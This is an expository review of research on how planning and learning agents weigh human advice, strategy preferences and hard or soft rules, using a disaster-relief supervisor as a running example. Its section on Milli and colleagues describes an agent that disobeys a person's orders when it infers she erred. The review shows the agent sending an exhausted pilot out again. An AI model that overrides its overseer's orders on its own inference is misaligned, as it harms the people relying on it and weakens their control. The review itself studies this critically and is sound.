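With C = 0.8, one "right" label makes this probability 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A "right" and a "wrong" label cancel out and leave it at 50%.

This formula allows for several good actions in the same situation. In their main algorithm, Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher has only one best action in mind, so praise for one action also counts against the others. The weight that the labels give to action a is then

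π_F(a) = C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

The agent also uses the rewards it has received to estimate π_R(a), the probability that a is the best action. For each action, it multiplies the two estimates, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. It chooses each action with the resulting probability.

To apply this to the relief team, we can treat a recommendation as a "right" label for the option it favours. Suppose the agent's own experience gives a 70% chance that the truck is best and a 30% chance that the helicopter is. The supervisor recommends the helicopter, and C is 0.8. The helicopter's product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the truck's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the agent chooses the helicopter with probability 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The table shows the result for other values of C, and what happens if the supervisor repeats the recommendation:

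| C | Chance of helicopter after one recommendation | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 87% |

At C = 0.5, advice has no influence, because advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Both C and 1 − C equal 0.5, so the labels multiply every option's probability by the same number, which cancels out when the agent rescales. The agent keeps its original 30%, however often the supervisor repeats her advice. Below 0.5, the advice counts in reverse, since an adviser who is usually wrong between two options shows the agent which one to avoid.

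In this example, a single recommendation makes the agent favour the helicopter only if C is higher than the agent's own confidence in the truck. If the agent is 90% sure of the truck, one recommendation from a supervisor who is right 80% of the time won't change its preference.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher whose accuracy they could control. In every condition they tried, the agent did about as well as an agent with no teacher, or better, even when labels were rare or often wrong. They then gave the agent wrong values of C. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned about as slowly as it would have with no teacher. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, but they warn that trusting the teacher too much can lead to a poor policy, especially if labels are rare.

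In the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), learners at first accepted all advice, and even a small proportion of bad advice slowed them considerably. They collected more reward once they had an "obedience" parameter that let them disregard some advice.

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers and set C at 0.7. On two Pac-Man boards, agents without a teacher averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. With labels from a simulated teacher they averaged 444 and 372, and with the volunteers' labels 462 and 413. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and marked any departure from it as wrong, even if the move was part of another way to win. A supervisor who rejects every method except her favourite would make the same mistake. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that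 the volunteers did better because they approved of several good strategies.

The volunteers' labels helped even though C was only a guess. An agent can also estimate C as it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021), the agent does this by comparing each trainer's labels with the action that its own experience suggests is best. In a simulation with eight trainers whose true reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the correct values, and the agent learned better than one that assumed 0.8 for everyone. When there was only one trainer, a wrong fixed value severely harmed learning.

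The agent's own experience is a questionable basis for judging an adviser, however, because advice is most useful when the agent knows little, which is also when it judges advisers worst. In a game it can correct an early misjudgement over hundreds of rounds, but a relief agent may have to act on the first recommendation it receives. Yamagata and colleagues also use one average reliability for each trainer, though they suggest estimating it separately for different groups of situations. A coordinator might know the west coast's charities very well but know little about helicopters, and a single C would give her recommendations too little weight on charities and too much on helicopters.

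Another problem is that the formula treats each label as independent evidence, which is why a second recommendation raises the chance of the helicopter from 63% to 87%. But Cederborg and colleagues note that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

C is also defined as the chance of being right, so it requires a right answer, as in a game with a score. If the supervisor just wants helicopters on the west coast, it makes no sense to say that she is 80% likely to be correct. In that case, the agent needs to know what she wants.

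### What the supervisor is trying to achieve

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare two agents that receive orders from the same person. One always obeys, while the other uses her orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever would best achieve it, even if she ordered something else.

In each round of their model, the person orders an action and the agent decides whether to carry it out. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters to her. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as time and fuel, and the agent has to estimate the weights. The person sometimes makes mistakes. She orders action a with a probability proportional to

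e^(value of a / β)

so she is more likely to order better actions, and costly mistakes are rarer than small ones. If β is close to 0 she almost never errs, and if it is very large she orders at random.

A small example shows why disobedience can help. Suppose the supervisor cares about either speed or fuel, and the agent starts with no idea which. The helicopter is faster and the truck uses less fuel. She orders the vehicle that suits her aim 80% of the time, so each order multiplies the odds of the corresponding aim by four. If she first orders a truck, the agent concludes that she probably wants to save fuel, and it sends the truck.

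But suppose her first three orders are for helicopters. The odds that she cares about speed are now 64 to 1. If her fourth order is for a truck, the odds fall to 16 to 1, which still means a 94% chance that speed is her aim. If a wrong choice would be equally bad either way, the agent treats the fourth order as a slip and sends a helicopter, while the obedient agent sends the truck.

An estimate of the supervisor's aim also applies to situations she has never mentioned, whereas policy shaping uses each label only in the situation where the teacher gave it.

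Milli and colleagues prove that if the agent's model is correct, the best possible agent never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. They also prove that this agent always obeys if and only if the person never makes mistakes. As it learns the person's aims, it eventually follows orders only when they are the best choice. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the agent can gain over an obedient one in the end, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

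These results depend on strong assumptions. Each round is independent of the last, so an action now doesn't affect which actions are possible later. The person's aims stay the same, her mistakes follow the formula, and she doesn't change her orders after seeing the agent disobey. Most importantly, the agent has to know every feature she might care about.

Suppose the supervisor ordered a truck in the fourth round because the helicopter pilot had been flying for fourteen hours. The agent's model includes only speed and fuel, so it can't represent this reason. The agent therefore treats a sensible order as a mistake and sends the exhausted pilot out again. Obeying her would have been better, and the more confident the agent is about her earlier orders, the more likely it is to make this error.

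Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with ten actions and ten features. When the agent's model lacked some of the features that mattered, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the agent more obedient, and it still did better than the one that always obeyed. An agent of this kind can follow an order only if some set of feature weights would make that order the best choice, and extra features make it more likely that such weights exist.

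The method of estimation also matters. One option is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the person's orders so far most probable. An agent that uses it will obey the first order if any possible weights would justify it. The agent also doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, because a wrong value of β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In policy shaping, by contrast, a wrong value of C changes what the agent does.

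Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to test for missing features. The agent always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it checks whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, agents with this test did better than agents without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

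However, the test wouldn't prevent the tired pilot's mistake. An agent that knows about fuel would pass the test, because the order for a truck makes sense on its own and looks wrong only in light of the earlier orders.

Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their argument concerns orders for single actions, and it's not obvious how to extend it to standing preferences. A supervisor gives an order while looking at the situation, but she states a standing preference before she knows exactly where it will apply. She may have thought about the preference more carefully, but it's also more likely to be applied to a case she didn't foresee. Their model doesn't determine how many orders' worth of evidence such a preference should count for.

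### Weight learned from results

An agent can also learn how much to trust advice without an explicit model of the adviser. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) tried this with agents that learn by trial and error in BabyAI, a set of simple tasks on a grid. The hints came from a language model, Llama 3 70B, rather than a person.

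Every five or ten steps, the language model received the task, a text map of the grid and the agent's last few actions, and gave a hint about what to do next. The agent received this hint as an extra input, alongside its view of the grid and a marker showing whether a hint was available. Training did not require the agent to follow hints. It would make the agent more likely to follow them in situations where doing so tended to lead to reward, and less likely in others.

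Jain and Grossmann compared these agents with others that received no hints, and with others that received perfect hints from a planner. After training, they succeeded at the tasks this often:

| Task | No hints | Hints every 10 steps | Hints every 5 steps | Perfect hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a particular door | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
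| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The main gain was on the hardest task, where hints every five steps raised the success rate from 17.2% to 29.5%, a relative improvement of 71%. On the easiest task, hints did not change the final result but sped up learning. Agents reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 steps with hints, compared with 1.08 million without.

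However, the improvement on the hardest task almost disappeared when the hints came every ten steps. It was also much smaller when the agents received the text of their task along with the hints. They then succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with 15.9% with the text alone. These success rates come without margins of error, so it's hard to know how much of the 71% a repeat of the experiment would reproduce.

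It's also unclear how well the agents learned to ignore bad hints, because Jain and Grossmann didn't measure how often they followed right and wrong ones. In a sample of 30 of the language model's hints, 73% matched the best action. On the door task, perfect hints raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, but the language model's hints raised it by less than one. If the agents had been good at telling right hints from wrong ones, they should have kept more of that benefit. They may instead have learned to give all hints little weight, which would limit the harm from bad advice at the expense of ignoring good advice.

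Jain and Grossmann had less success with hints that named a subgoal, such as going to a particular object, than with hints that named the next action. The subgoal hints didn't seem to help, even when a perfect planner supplied them on the easiest task. This is discouraging because a strategy preference is more like a subgoal than a suggested next step. But agents can already master the easiest task alone, so it isn't a very demanding test of strategic advice.

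Learning the weight from results also takes far more advice than a human supervisor could give. The agents trained for 3 to 5 million steps, which means at least 600,000 hints at one hint every five steps. A relief coordinator might make a dozen recommendations a day. Engineers could train an agent in simulation first, but it would learn how much to trust the simulated adviser, and a real supervisor might be better or worse.

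The agent also learns how much weight to give advice only from the reward it receives in training. If the reward depends on whether the survey gets done and how quickly, the agent can learn that a supervisor's helicopter recommendations save time. But if she recommends helicopters because trucks would block the road for ambulances, following her recommendations earns no extra reward, so training does not teach the agent to follow them.

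## Laboratory experiments in which people state strategies

The formal models assume that advice is already in a form the agent can use. They don't address whether people can state strategies worth following, or whether those strategies can be put into that form. In 1996, Myers proposed planners that take advice, but according to Kim and colleagues, who measured the benefits two decades later, nobody did so at the time.

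### Advice from people new to a problem

Kim and colleagues gave 36 people, mostly students, two problems from the International Planning Competitions. In Zenotravel, planes carry passengers between cities and use fuel at a rate that depends on their speed. In Satellite, satellites with different instruments must observe targets in space. Each person worked on both problems at one of three levels of complexity, with 12 people at each level. At the propositional level, a plan is better if it has fewer actions. The numerical level adds quantities such as fuel, and at the temporal level actions take time and can overlap.

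Participants saw each problem as a map with tables. They had 30 minutes to write a strategy and a full plan, and spent about six minutes on the strategy. The researchers could encode 53 of the 72 strategies as soft preferences in PDDL 3.0. Each strategy carried a penalty of 20% of the problem's estimated cost, divided evenly among its preferences if it needed more than one.

A planner then searched for 30 minutes with a participant's strategy, and the researchers compared the result with the plan it found without any advice. They left the penalties out of this comparison, so a plan earned no credit just for following the strategy. The average costs were as follows, with lower costs being better:

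| Problem | Strategies encoded | Planner alone | Planner with strategy | People's own plans | Reported gain from strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel, propositional | 7 | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 1.7% |
| Zenotravel, numerical | 11 | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 13.0% |
| Zenotravel, temporal | 7 | 806 | 707 | 656 | 11.5% |
| Satellite, propositional | 10 | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | −2.5% |
| Satellite, numerical | 9 | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 15.9% |
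| Satellite, temporal | 9 | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 9.8% |

The gains in the four numerical and temporal conditions are statistically significant, but the differences in the two propositional conditions are not. The gain calculated from the costs for temporal Zenotravel is about 12%, slightly more than the reported figure. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the mean of the four significant conditions. The mean across all six is about 8%.

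In the propositional Satellite problem, the planner had already found the shortest possible plan, at 43 actions, so advice could not improve it. Four of the ten strategies left the length unchanged. The other six made the plan somewhat longer, but the average length rose by only about one action.

In the other five conditions, people's own plans were better than the planner's, even when the planner had their advice. The strategies closed about three quarters of the gap between the planner and the people in numerical Satellite, but less than a quarter in numerical Zenotravel. So a short strategy can leave out much of what made the person's plan good. Six of the 72 handwritten plans were invalid because they broke a limit or missed a goal. Kim and colleagues report that the strategies behind these plans still helped the planner, so people can apparently give useful advice on a problem they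 can't reliably solve.

The experiment has no condition with irrelevant preferences, which would have helped to interpret the gains. These planners don't examine every possible plan, so any extra preference may change which ones they consider. Each condition also has only one baseline plan. If the planner did badly on that run by chance, almost any change to the search would look like an improvement. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 60 and 120 minutes of search and found consistent results, so the baseline wasn't poor merely because the planner ran out of time.

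The strategies also made the planner's output more like the participants' own plans. The researchers measured this by recall and relative sequencing. Recall is the share of actions in a person's plan that also appeared in the planner's with exactly the same details, and relative sequencing is the share of pairs of actions that came in the right order. Both rose in all six conditions. In numerical Zenotravel, recall rose from 12% to 24% and sequencing from 28% to 64%, while in propositional Satellite recall rose only from 58% to 59%. Kim and colleagues hope that people will find such plans easier to understand, but they didn't test this with readers.

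Participants gave all this advice before execution, and no closed road or broken helicopter disrupted their plans. Newcomers can state a useful strategy within minutes when they can see the whole problem, and that finding carries over to execution time. But a relief coordinator sees only part of her problem, and it changes while she watches. She also has less information when she states a standing preference, because it applies to surveys that nobody has planned yet, whereas the participants were advising on a problem they were already solving. One participant wrote "I tried to have every passenger meet in city2", which sounds like a description of a finished plan. Kim and colleagues suggest that strategies could also help with other problems of the same type, but they didn't test this.

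### Calling plays while robots are moving

In experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture-the-flag, people were in charge of robots during the game. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports on participants who supervised up to eight robots against an opposing team of the same size. They used a simple version of Playbook, an interface that lets an operator call "plays" as a sports coach does.

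Furukawa (2005), in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, describes three levels of instruction. With waypoint control, the operator picks a destination and the robot moves there. A play is a programmed behaviour, such as patrolling the border or circling in defence. With a superplay, which combines several plays, the operator tells a group of robots to attack, defend or do both.

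A play resembles a strategy preference because the operator chooses the general method and the robot works out the movements. But the operator's choice is final, and the robot has no plan of its own to weigh it against, so these experiments can't show how much weight an agent should give to advice. They do show what happens when people choose among methods under time pressure.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' first experiment, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened missions when the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. In the second, operators did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. Manual control probably helped because a programmed play can be wrong for the situation. Furukawa attributes the weakness of less flexible interfaces to poor automation and unexpected events.

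The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in the levels of instruction available and in whether the operator could command one robot, all of them, or a group of any size. People performed better with the flexible interfaces when they controlled four robots, but not when they controlled eight.

One explanation is that choosing takes attention. In the most flexible interface, an operator has to choose between a waypoint, a play and a superplay, select the robots, and then give the instruction. Participants reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four. They also reported a higher workload with waypoints alone than with interfaces that included plays, so the plays themselves don't seem to be the source of the workload.

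Furukawa tested this explanation by simulating operators, with 1,000 trials for each interface and number of robots. The simulation broke the operator's work into small mental tasks and added up the effort they required. It produced a pattern of workload close to the one participants had reported. However, Furukawa had assumed that decisions would take longer with more options, and that operators would have to intervene twice as often with eight robots, so the simulation was bound to show that flexibility added some workload. The agreement makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't establish that workload cancelled the benefit.

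If the explanation is right, a person supervising many agents should do better by stating standing preferences than by making each decision separately. A coordinator who has stated her helicopter rule doesn't have to choose a vehicle for every survey. However, the RoboFlag experiments didn't include such rules, and an operator who relies on standing rules may be slower to notice when one no longer suits the situation.

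### Asking only when the planner is unsure

Another way to save the supervisor's attention is to ask for her preferences only when they are likely to change the plan. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built a planner, PGPlanner, that decides when to ask. It is a hierarchical planner and usually has several methods of breaking a task into subtasks. Before choosing a method m, it simulates a few steps ahead and calculates a score:

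score(m) = 1/D + 1/L + A

L is the length of the plan after those steps, and D is the number of goal conditions that are still unmet. A is the number of the expert's preferences that favour the method minus the number that count against it. The planner converts the scores into probabilities:

p(m) = e^score(m) / (sum of e^score for all available methods)

It then measures its uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities, the sum of p(m) × log(1/p(m)). If the entropy is above 0.5, it asks the expert.

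Suppose a truck and a helicopter look equally good for a survey. Each has a probability of 50%, which gives an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the planner asks the supervisor. The supervisor answers that helicopters are better than trucks wherever the road is closed. This adds 1 to the helicopter's score and subtracts 1 from the truck's, which raises the helicopter's probability to 88% and lowers the entropy to 0.37. The planner tries the helicopter first and returns to the truck only if the helicopter doesn't lead to a complete plan. With two options, the planner stops asking once one reaches a probability of about 80%.

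The supervisor's answer is a standing preference, which she can limit to this survey or let cover every closed road. If it covers every closed road, it will also override the planner's estimates where the planner was never in doubt. While any goal condition is unmet, 1/D and 1/L are each at most 1, so the planner's estimates for two methods always differ by less than 2. A rule that favours one method and counts against another creates a difference of exactly 2. The preferences are soft in that no method becomes unavailable, but a single such rule always decides which of the two the planner tries first, unless another rule opposes it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their planner doesn't check the advice and assumes that the user is an expert.

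They tested PGPlanner on 190 problems in 12 domains, including card games, truck deliveries and stacking blocks. They compared it with planners that received all their preferences in advance, asked for them at random moments, or received none. PGPlanner solved the most problems within ten minutes in every domain, and its plans were the shortest on average. Its preferences changed the planner's decision 87% of the time when they applied, compared with 77% for preferences given in advance. The difference was large in the card game Freecell (92% against 71%) and almost zero in a domain about rockets (74% against 73%).

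Advice given in advance still did better than asking for advice at random in nine of the 12 domains. In Freecell, a single general rule, to prefer moves that finish a card immediately, led to shorter plans. Das and colleagues found it easy to write good rules for familiar games after a little practice, but harder to foresee what would matter in other domains. PGPlanner collected 80% of its preferences in the first 60% of the planning process, and their analysis indicates that earlier advice can save more.

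However, the researchers acted as the expert themselves. They knew how the planner worked and which version they hoped would win, and they could answer in the planner's terms. The results suggest that well-timed advice is more useful to the planner, but they don't show that a relief coordinator could give it.

Entropy also measures only the planner's uncertainty. If the planner is confident in the truck because its model omits the fact that trucks would block the ambulances, it won't ask the supervisor, who might know this. An agent that relies only on questions would miss such advice, so the supervisor also needs a way to volunteer it. If the agent asks during execution, she has to be available to answer, as she does when the agent needs her permission.

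### Sorting wishes into hard and soft

After a supervisor volunteers a preference, someone has to decide how strictly the agent should follow it. TIGER's weights and PDDL's penalties both require this to be set as a number. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *U-Define* how their earlier system, VeriPlan, similarly had users move a slider to set how strictly it should enforce each rule. Users found it difficult to choose a value and to tell what it changed.

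U-Define replaces the slider with rules that the user writes in ordinary language and marks as hard or soft. A language model, GPT-4, proposes three plans. A program called a model checker then tests each plan against a logical version of the hard rules, and GPT-4 rates from one to five stars how well the plan fits the soft ones. The user sees the results and can revise the rules.

U-Define keeps plans that break hard rules, lists the violations, and puts the plans with the fewest at the top. This avoids leaving an agent with nothing to do, as Myers and Morley's original filter could, but it works because a person reads the list and chooses a plan.

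Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Every participant used four versions in random order: one with both hard and soft rules, one with soft rules only, one with hard rules only and one with neither. The table compares the full version with the other three. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equivalent.

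| Full version compared with | Rated usefulness | Rated satisfaction | Rounds of fixing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of rule | higher (p = 0.0003) | higher (p = 0.005) | fewer (p < 0.0001) |
| Hard rules only | higher (p = 0.007) | higher (p = 0.04) | more (p = 0.0008) |
| Soft rules only | no significant difference | no significant difference | fewer (p = 0.02) |

People clearly preferred having rules to having none. Adding hard rules to soft ones reduced the number of corrections but had no significant effect on the ratings, so the case for adding them is weaker. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

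The number of corrections is also hard to interpret. Participants made the fewest with hard rules only, but not necessarily because the plans were better. The model checker took about three minutes per check, and several participants said they felt less motivated to refine rules they couldn't relax. With soft rules only, the system responded quickly and participants experimented more, but they had to look for violations themselves.

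In interviews, every participant valued the distinction between hard and soft rules. Nine set out their hard rules first and then used soft ones to adjust the plan. But five participants changed a soft rule to a hard one after a plan failed to satisfy it. For them, "hard" could mean that the system had missed something the first time, even if they would have accepted an exception. An agent that treats hard rules as strict limits may therefore act against its supervisor's wishes. For example, a supervisor who sees a truck on the coast and repeats her preference for a helicopter more forcefully may not want the agent to abandon the survey if the helicopter breaks down.

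The "hard" label also raised participants' expectations of the system. Six participants were more frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or failed to notice that a plan broke one, and one called repeated misses of a single rule "a deal breaker". The six tolerated similar failures with soft rules.

Lee and colleagues also asked six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, to try the full version on planning tasks from their work. Five found it useful, but they had no other version to compare it with. Both studies mainly measured people's opinions of the system and its plans, and nobody had to carry out the wedding plan.

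### From people's words to a planner's conditions

Many of the failures that annoyed U-Define's users began when the system translated their rules into logic. The same step cost Kim and colleagues a quarter of their strategies, although they had people do it. Two experimenters who knew PDDL translated each strategy by hand, which took about three minutes, and agreed with each other 90% of the time. Three of their translations were:

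| What the participant wrote | What the planner received |
|---|---|
| "Try to fly using plane1 as much as possible" | Always, any passenger who is in a plane is in plane1 |
| "I tried to have every passenger meet in city2" | At some point, all passengers are in city2 |
| "Whenever data storage exceeds 500, point towards the ground station within 5 time units" | Whenever a satellite's stored data reaches 500, it points at the ground station within 5 time units |

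The satellite rule loses almost nothing in translation because its author had already written it much like code. The plane1 rule loses more, because "as much as possible" is a matter of degree and the translation is a condition that a plan either meets or breaks. If one penalty covers all the passengers, a single trip on another plane incurs all of it, and using plane1 after that does not reduce it, as with Gerevini and Long's tourists.

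Other strategies referred to things the planner didn't track. One participant wanted fewer than five calibrations in total, but the Satellite problem had no count of calibrations, so the experimenters had to add one. They had to create new variables for 15 of the 53 strategies they encoded. For 13, they changed the quantity the planner minimised, for example to include the number of refuelling stops. Myers and Morley's supervisors would face the same difficulty if they asked for a distinction that no programmer had labelled, and a coordinator can't rewrite the agent's model of the world during an emergency.

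The experimenters couldn't encode 19 strategies, including "pass by any bottlenecks". A colleague given that advice could ask what counts as a bottleneck. The planner never received these 19 strategies, so the measured gains apply only to advice that was clear enough to translate.

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, automated the translation for the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. Their 230 participants saw where two opponents had placed their troops, then placed 14 of their own. They rated six aims from −100 to 100, such as keeping troops close together or fighting as many battles as possible. They also chose up to eight constraints from a set of templates, such as having troops on a particular continent. They then described the strategy in their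 own words, using 99 words on average. This produced 1,053 descriptions, each paired with the writer's answers.

The researchers trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, to recover those answers from the description and the positions of the troops. For each aim, it had to choose one of five bands between −100 and 100. It also had eight slots for constraints, and could fill each with one of about 190 possibilities or leave it empty. They compared it with 114 people recruited online and with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, using 30 descriptions that they had kept out of the training data:

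| Interpreter | Aims correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did significantly better than the people and ChatGPT, but it had learned from about a thousand descriptions by the same group of writers, while the others saw one worked example. The people were not experts in Risk, and GPT-3.5 is now far behind current models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well an experienced deputy or a recent language model would do.

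Even the best interpreter got fewer than half of the aims right. It got 69% of the constraint slots right, apparently including those it correctly left empty. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight slots right for only about one description in twenty. An agent that treated the output as hard constraints would often follow a rule its supervisor never stated.

Not all of these discrepancies are the interpreter's mistakes. Tambwekar and colleagues note that people may use the scale differently, so one player may rate fighting battles at 50 where another would give the same preference a 90. If two players describe different ratings in the same words, no interpreter can recover both ratings from the text alone. A better translator could make fewer errors with the information in the text, but it would have to query the player for anything the text leaves out.

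Real instructions would probably be harder to translate. Participants wrote their descriptions after choosing from the templates, and were encouraged to mention their choices, so they may have borrowed the templates' wording. When a description mentioned a constraint its writer hadn't selected, or left out one they had, the researchers edited the response so that the description and selections matched. They also didn't have an agent play Risk using the translations, so it isn't clear which translation errors would affect the outcome of a game.

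A system can ask fixed questions instead of taking free text. In *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks*, Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024) used three questions about how a person likes to play Risk to select a strategy, and tested with 60 participants how well it matched the person's preferences. The study was about recommending strategies to people, but the same questions could help a supervisor who can't put her strategy into words, because each recommended strategy is already a set of goals and constraints that a Risk-playing program can follow. She could only get a strategy that the designers had prepared, like a RoboFlag operator choosing a play.

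U-Define keeps the free text but translates each hard rule into logic and then back into ordinary language, so the user can reject a misreading. Lee and colleagues examined 36 of the participants' rules and report 83% accuracy for the translation into logic. This figure measures how closely the text of each formula resembled one that the researchers had written, not how often the formula was correct. In 13 cases the translator used the wrong name for an event or condition, so the model checker could search for something that the plan listed under another name.

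A formula can also look nearly right but mean something else. One rule required someone to give the cook a snack during the cooking. The translation required only that the cook get a snack at some point, so a plan that provided it after dinner would pass. Translated back, such a rule might read "the cook is eventually given a snack", and a busy user could easily approve it. The model checker is rigorous, but it compares the translated rule with a translation of the plan, which can also contain errors. In one plan, the system recorded a step for dicing tomatoes as mixing.

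A language-model agent can act on a supervisor's sentence without translating it into a formula. The sentence is then not limited to what PDDL or Risk templates can express, and a word such as "bottleneck" doesn't have to match a variable. But the supervisor has no formula to inspect, so unless the agent explains its interpretation before acting, she learns it from what the agent does.

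## Field exercises with teams following a human strategy

The participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could see the whole problem before they gave advice, but a rescue team must choose a strategy before it knows who is hurt or what is broken. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded software for such teams through its COORDINATORS programme. USC Viterbi's *ISI Software to Blow Away the Fog of War Excels in Trials* (2007) reported that, after two years of simulated tests, the next step was to try the software in the field.

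*Enabling Flexible Human Strategic Guidance for Multi-Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) describes five exercises, two in Rome, New York, and three in a park in Herndon, Virginia. *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination* (Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez, 2011) compares the teams' results in three park exercises. One team used the researchers' software, STaC, short for subteams, tasks and constraints.

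### Ninety minutes in a park

Each team had eight people in the field, called field agents, and two commanders at a base. Footpaths served as roads, and 15 sites might contain injured people or damaged gas, power and water substations. A team earned points for repairs and for getting each injured person to a hospital or working clinic before that person's deadline. Each scenario offered over 100 repairs and rescues, which would have taken more than 400 actions. No team could finish them all in 90 minutes, so teams had to choose which ones to attempt.

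Independent evaluators picked the scenarios. A day ahead, they gave the teams the map, the points for each kind of job and a range for the number of injured at each site. To find the actual injuries and damage, a team member had to survey the site in person after a colleague with the right skills had turned off the gas and power. Three specialists could do major repairs to gas, power or water. A medical specialist could load any casualty alone, but without that specialist, loading a critically injured person took two people. The other four team members had various minor skills. The evaluators also blocked roads, disabled vehicles and declared team members injured.

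Three teams competed after a week's training. The first had only radios. The second had radios and rugged tablets that ran STaC and had GPS and a mobile connection. The third had similar equipment but used software that another group had built using a different approach.

The radio team also had a strategy, and a retired US Marines commander coached the team. Its strategy was to form subteams, give each a route and a limited set of jobs, and let the people on site work out the details. The commanders still had a lot to track. In one of Maheswaran and colleagues' examples, a commander sends the power specialist to a site where a teammate has found damage. The teammate then tries a repair that will probably fail, but it works, so the commander has to remember to redirect the specialist while other people are calling in. Such decisions could take minutes, and commanders sometimes forgot to pass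 them on.

### Writing a strategy before anyone knows the tasks

A STaC strategy consists of one or more threads. Each thread names a subteam and lists, in order, what that subteam should do. An entry can be a known goal, such as turning off the gas at a site, or a type of goal at a location, such as "rescue the injured at site a". The second form lets the planner assign people to work that nobody has discovered yet.

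Entries can also carry limits. A timing limit makes an entry valid only when more or less than a certain time remains. For example, two specialists might make repairs until ten minutes before the end and then switch to rescues. A capability limit caps how often people may use a skill. This example from the paper has five people, A1 to A5, and five sites, a to e:

| Thread | Subteam | What it should do |
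|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | Survey a, b, c and d |
| 2 | A2, A3 | Repair gas at a and b |
| 3 | A4, A5 | Repair power at c and d |
| 4 | A1, A4 | Repair water at a and b |
| 5 | A2, A3, A5 | Rescue injured people at a, b and c, dropping off at most six |
| 6 | A1 to A5 | Rescue critically injured people at d and e |

(Nobody turns off the gas or surveys site e, presumably because the example is simplified.)

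The first three threads can run at the same time. Each person then moves to the next thread that includes them, so A4 goes from power repairs to water repairs while A5 joins the rescues. The cap of six keeps the rescuers from spending the rest of the exercise at the first three sites, because the critically injured also need them. In thread 6 everyone works on those rescues until time runs out.

The planner doesn't have to foresee what A1 will find when surveying b. If A1 finds no gas damage, A2 and A3 can skip b and start thread 5 as soon as they finish at a. If A1 finds damage that one person can repair, the software sends one of them to b and the other straight to the rescues.

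Myers and Morley's rules state what to prefer under certain conditions. A STaC strategy instead divides one particular problem into smaller ones that software can solve separately, as Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues explain in *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*. Its limits are also hard constraints, because the software removes all the work that the strategy disallows before it assigns anyone. If the rescuers in thread 5 find a seventh injured person, they can't exceed the cap, however valuable another rescue would be, although a planner can write a later thread that sends them back.

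### Deciding who can leave

To determine when someone can move on, the software keeps a list of the skills required for the remaining work at a site. Maheswaran and colleagues call this list the total capability requirement. The software builds it up from the individual actions, including any work that must be done first, and updates it as people finish tasks or deadlines pass.

Suppose a site has one gas fault that a single person can repair and another that needs two people working together. The software searches for two people with gas skills because that is the most any one job needs at once. It checks every possible group of available people, which is quick because eight people can form only 255 groups, and discards those that lack a required skill. It keeps the smallest remaining group and releases everyone else to their next entry.

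If several groups are equally small, the software keeps the one whose members are easiest to replace. Each skill is worth 1 divided by the number of people who have it, and a person's value is the total worth of their skills. If four people can do minor gas repairs, that skill adds 1/4 to each person's value, while a skill that only one person has adds 1. So when either could do the job, the software tends to keep the generalist there and let the specialist move on.

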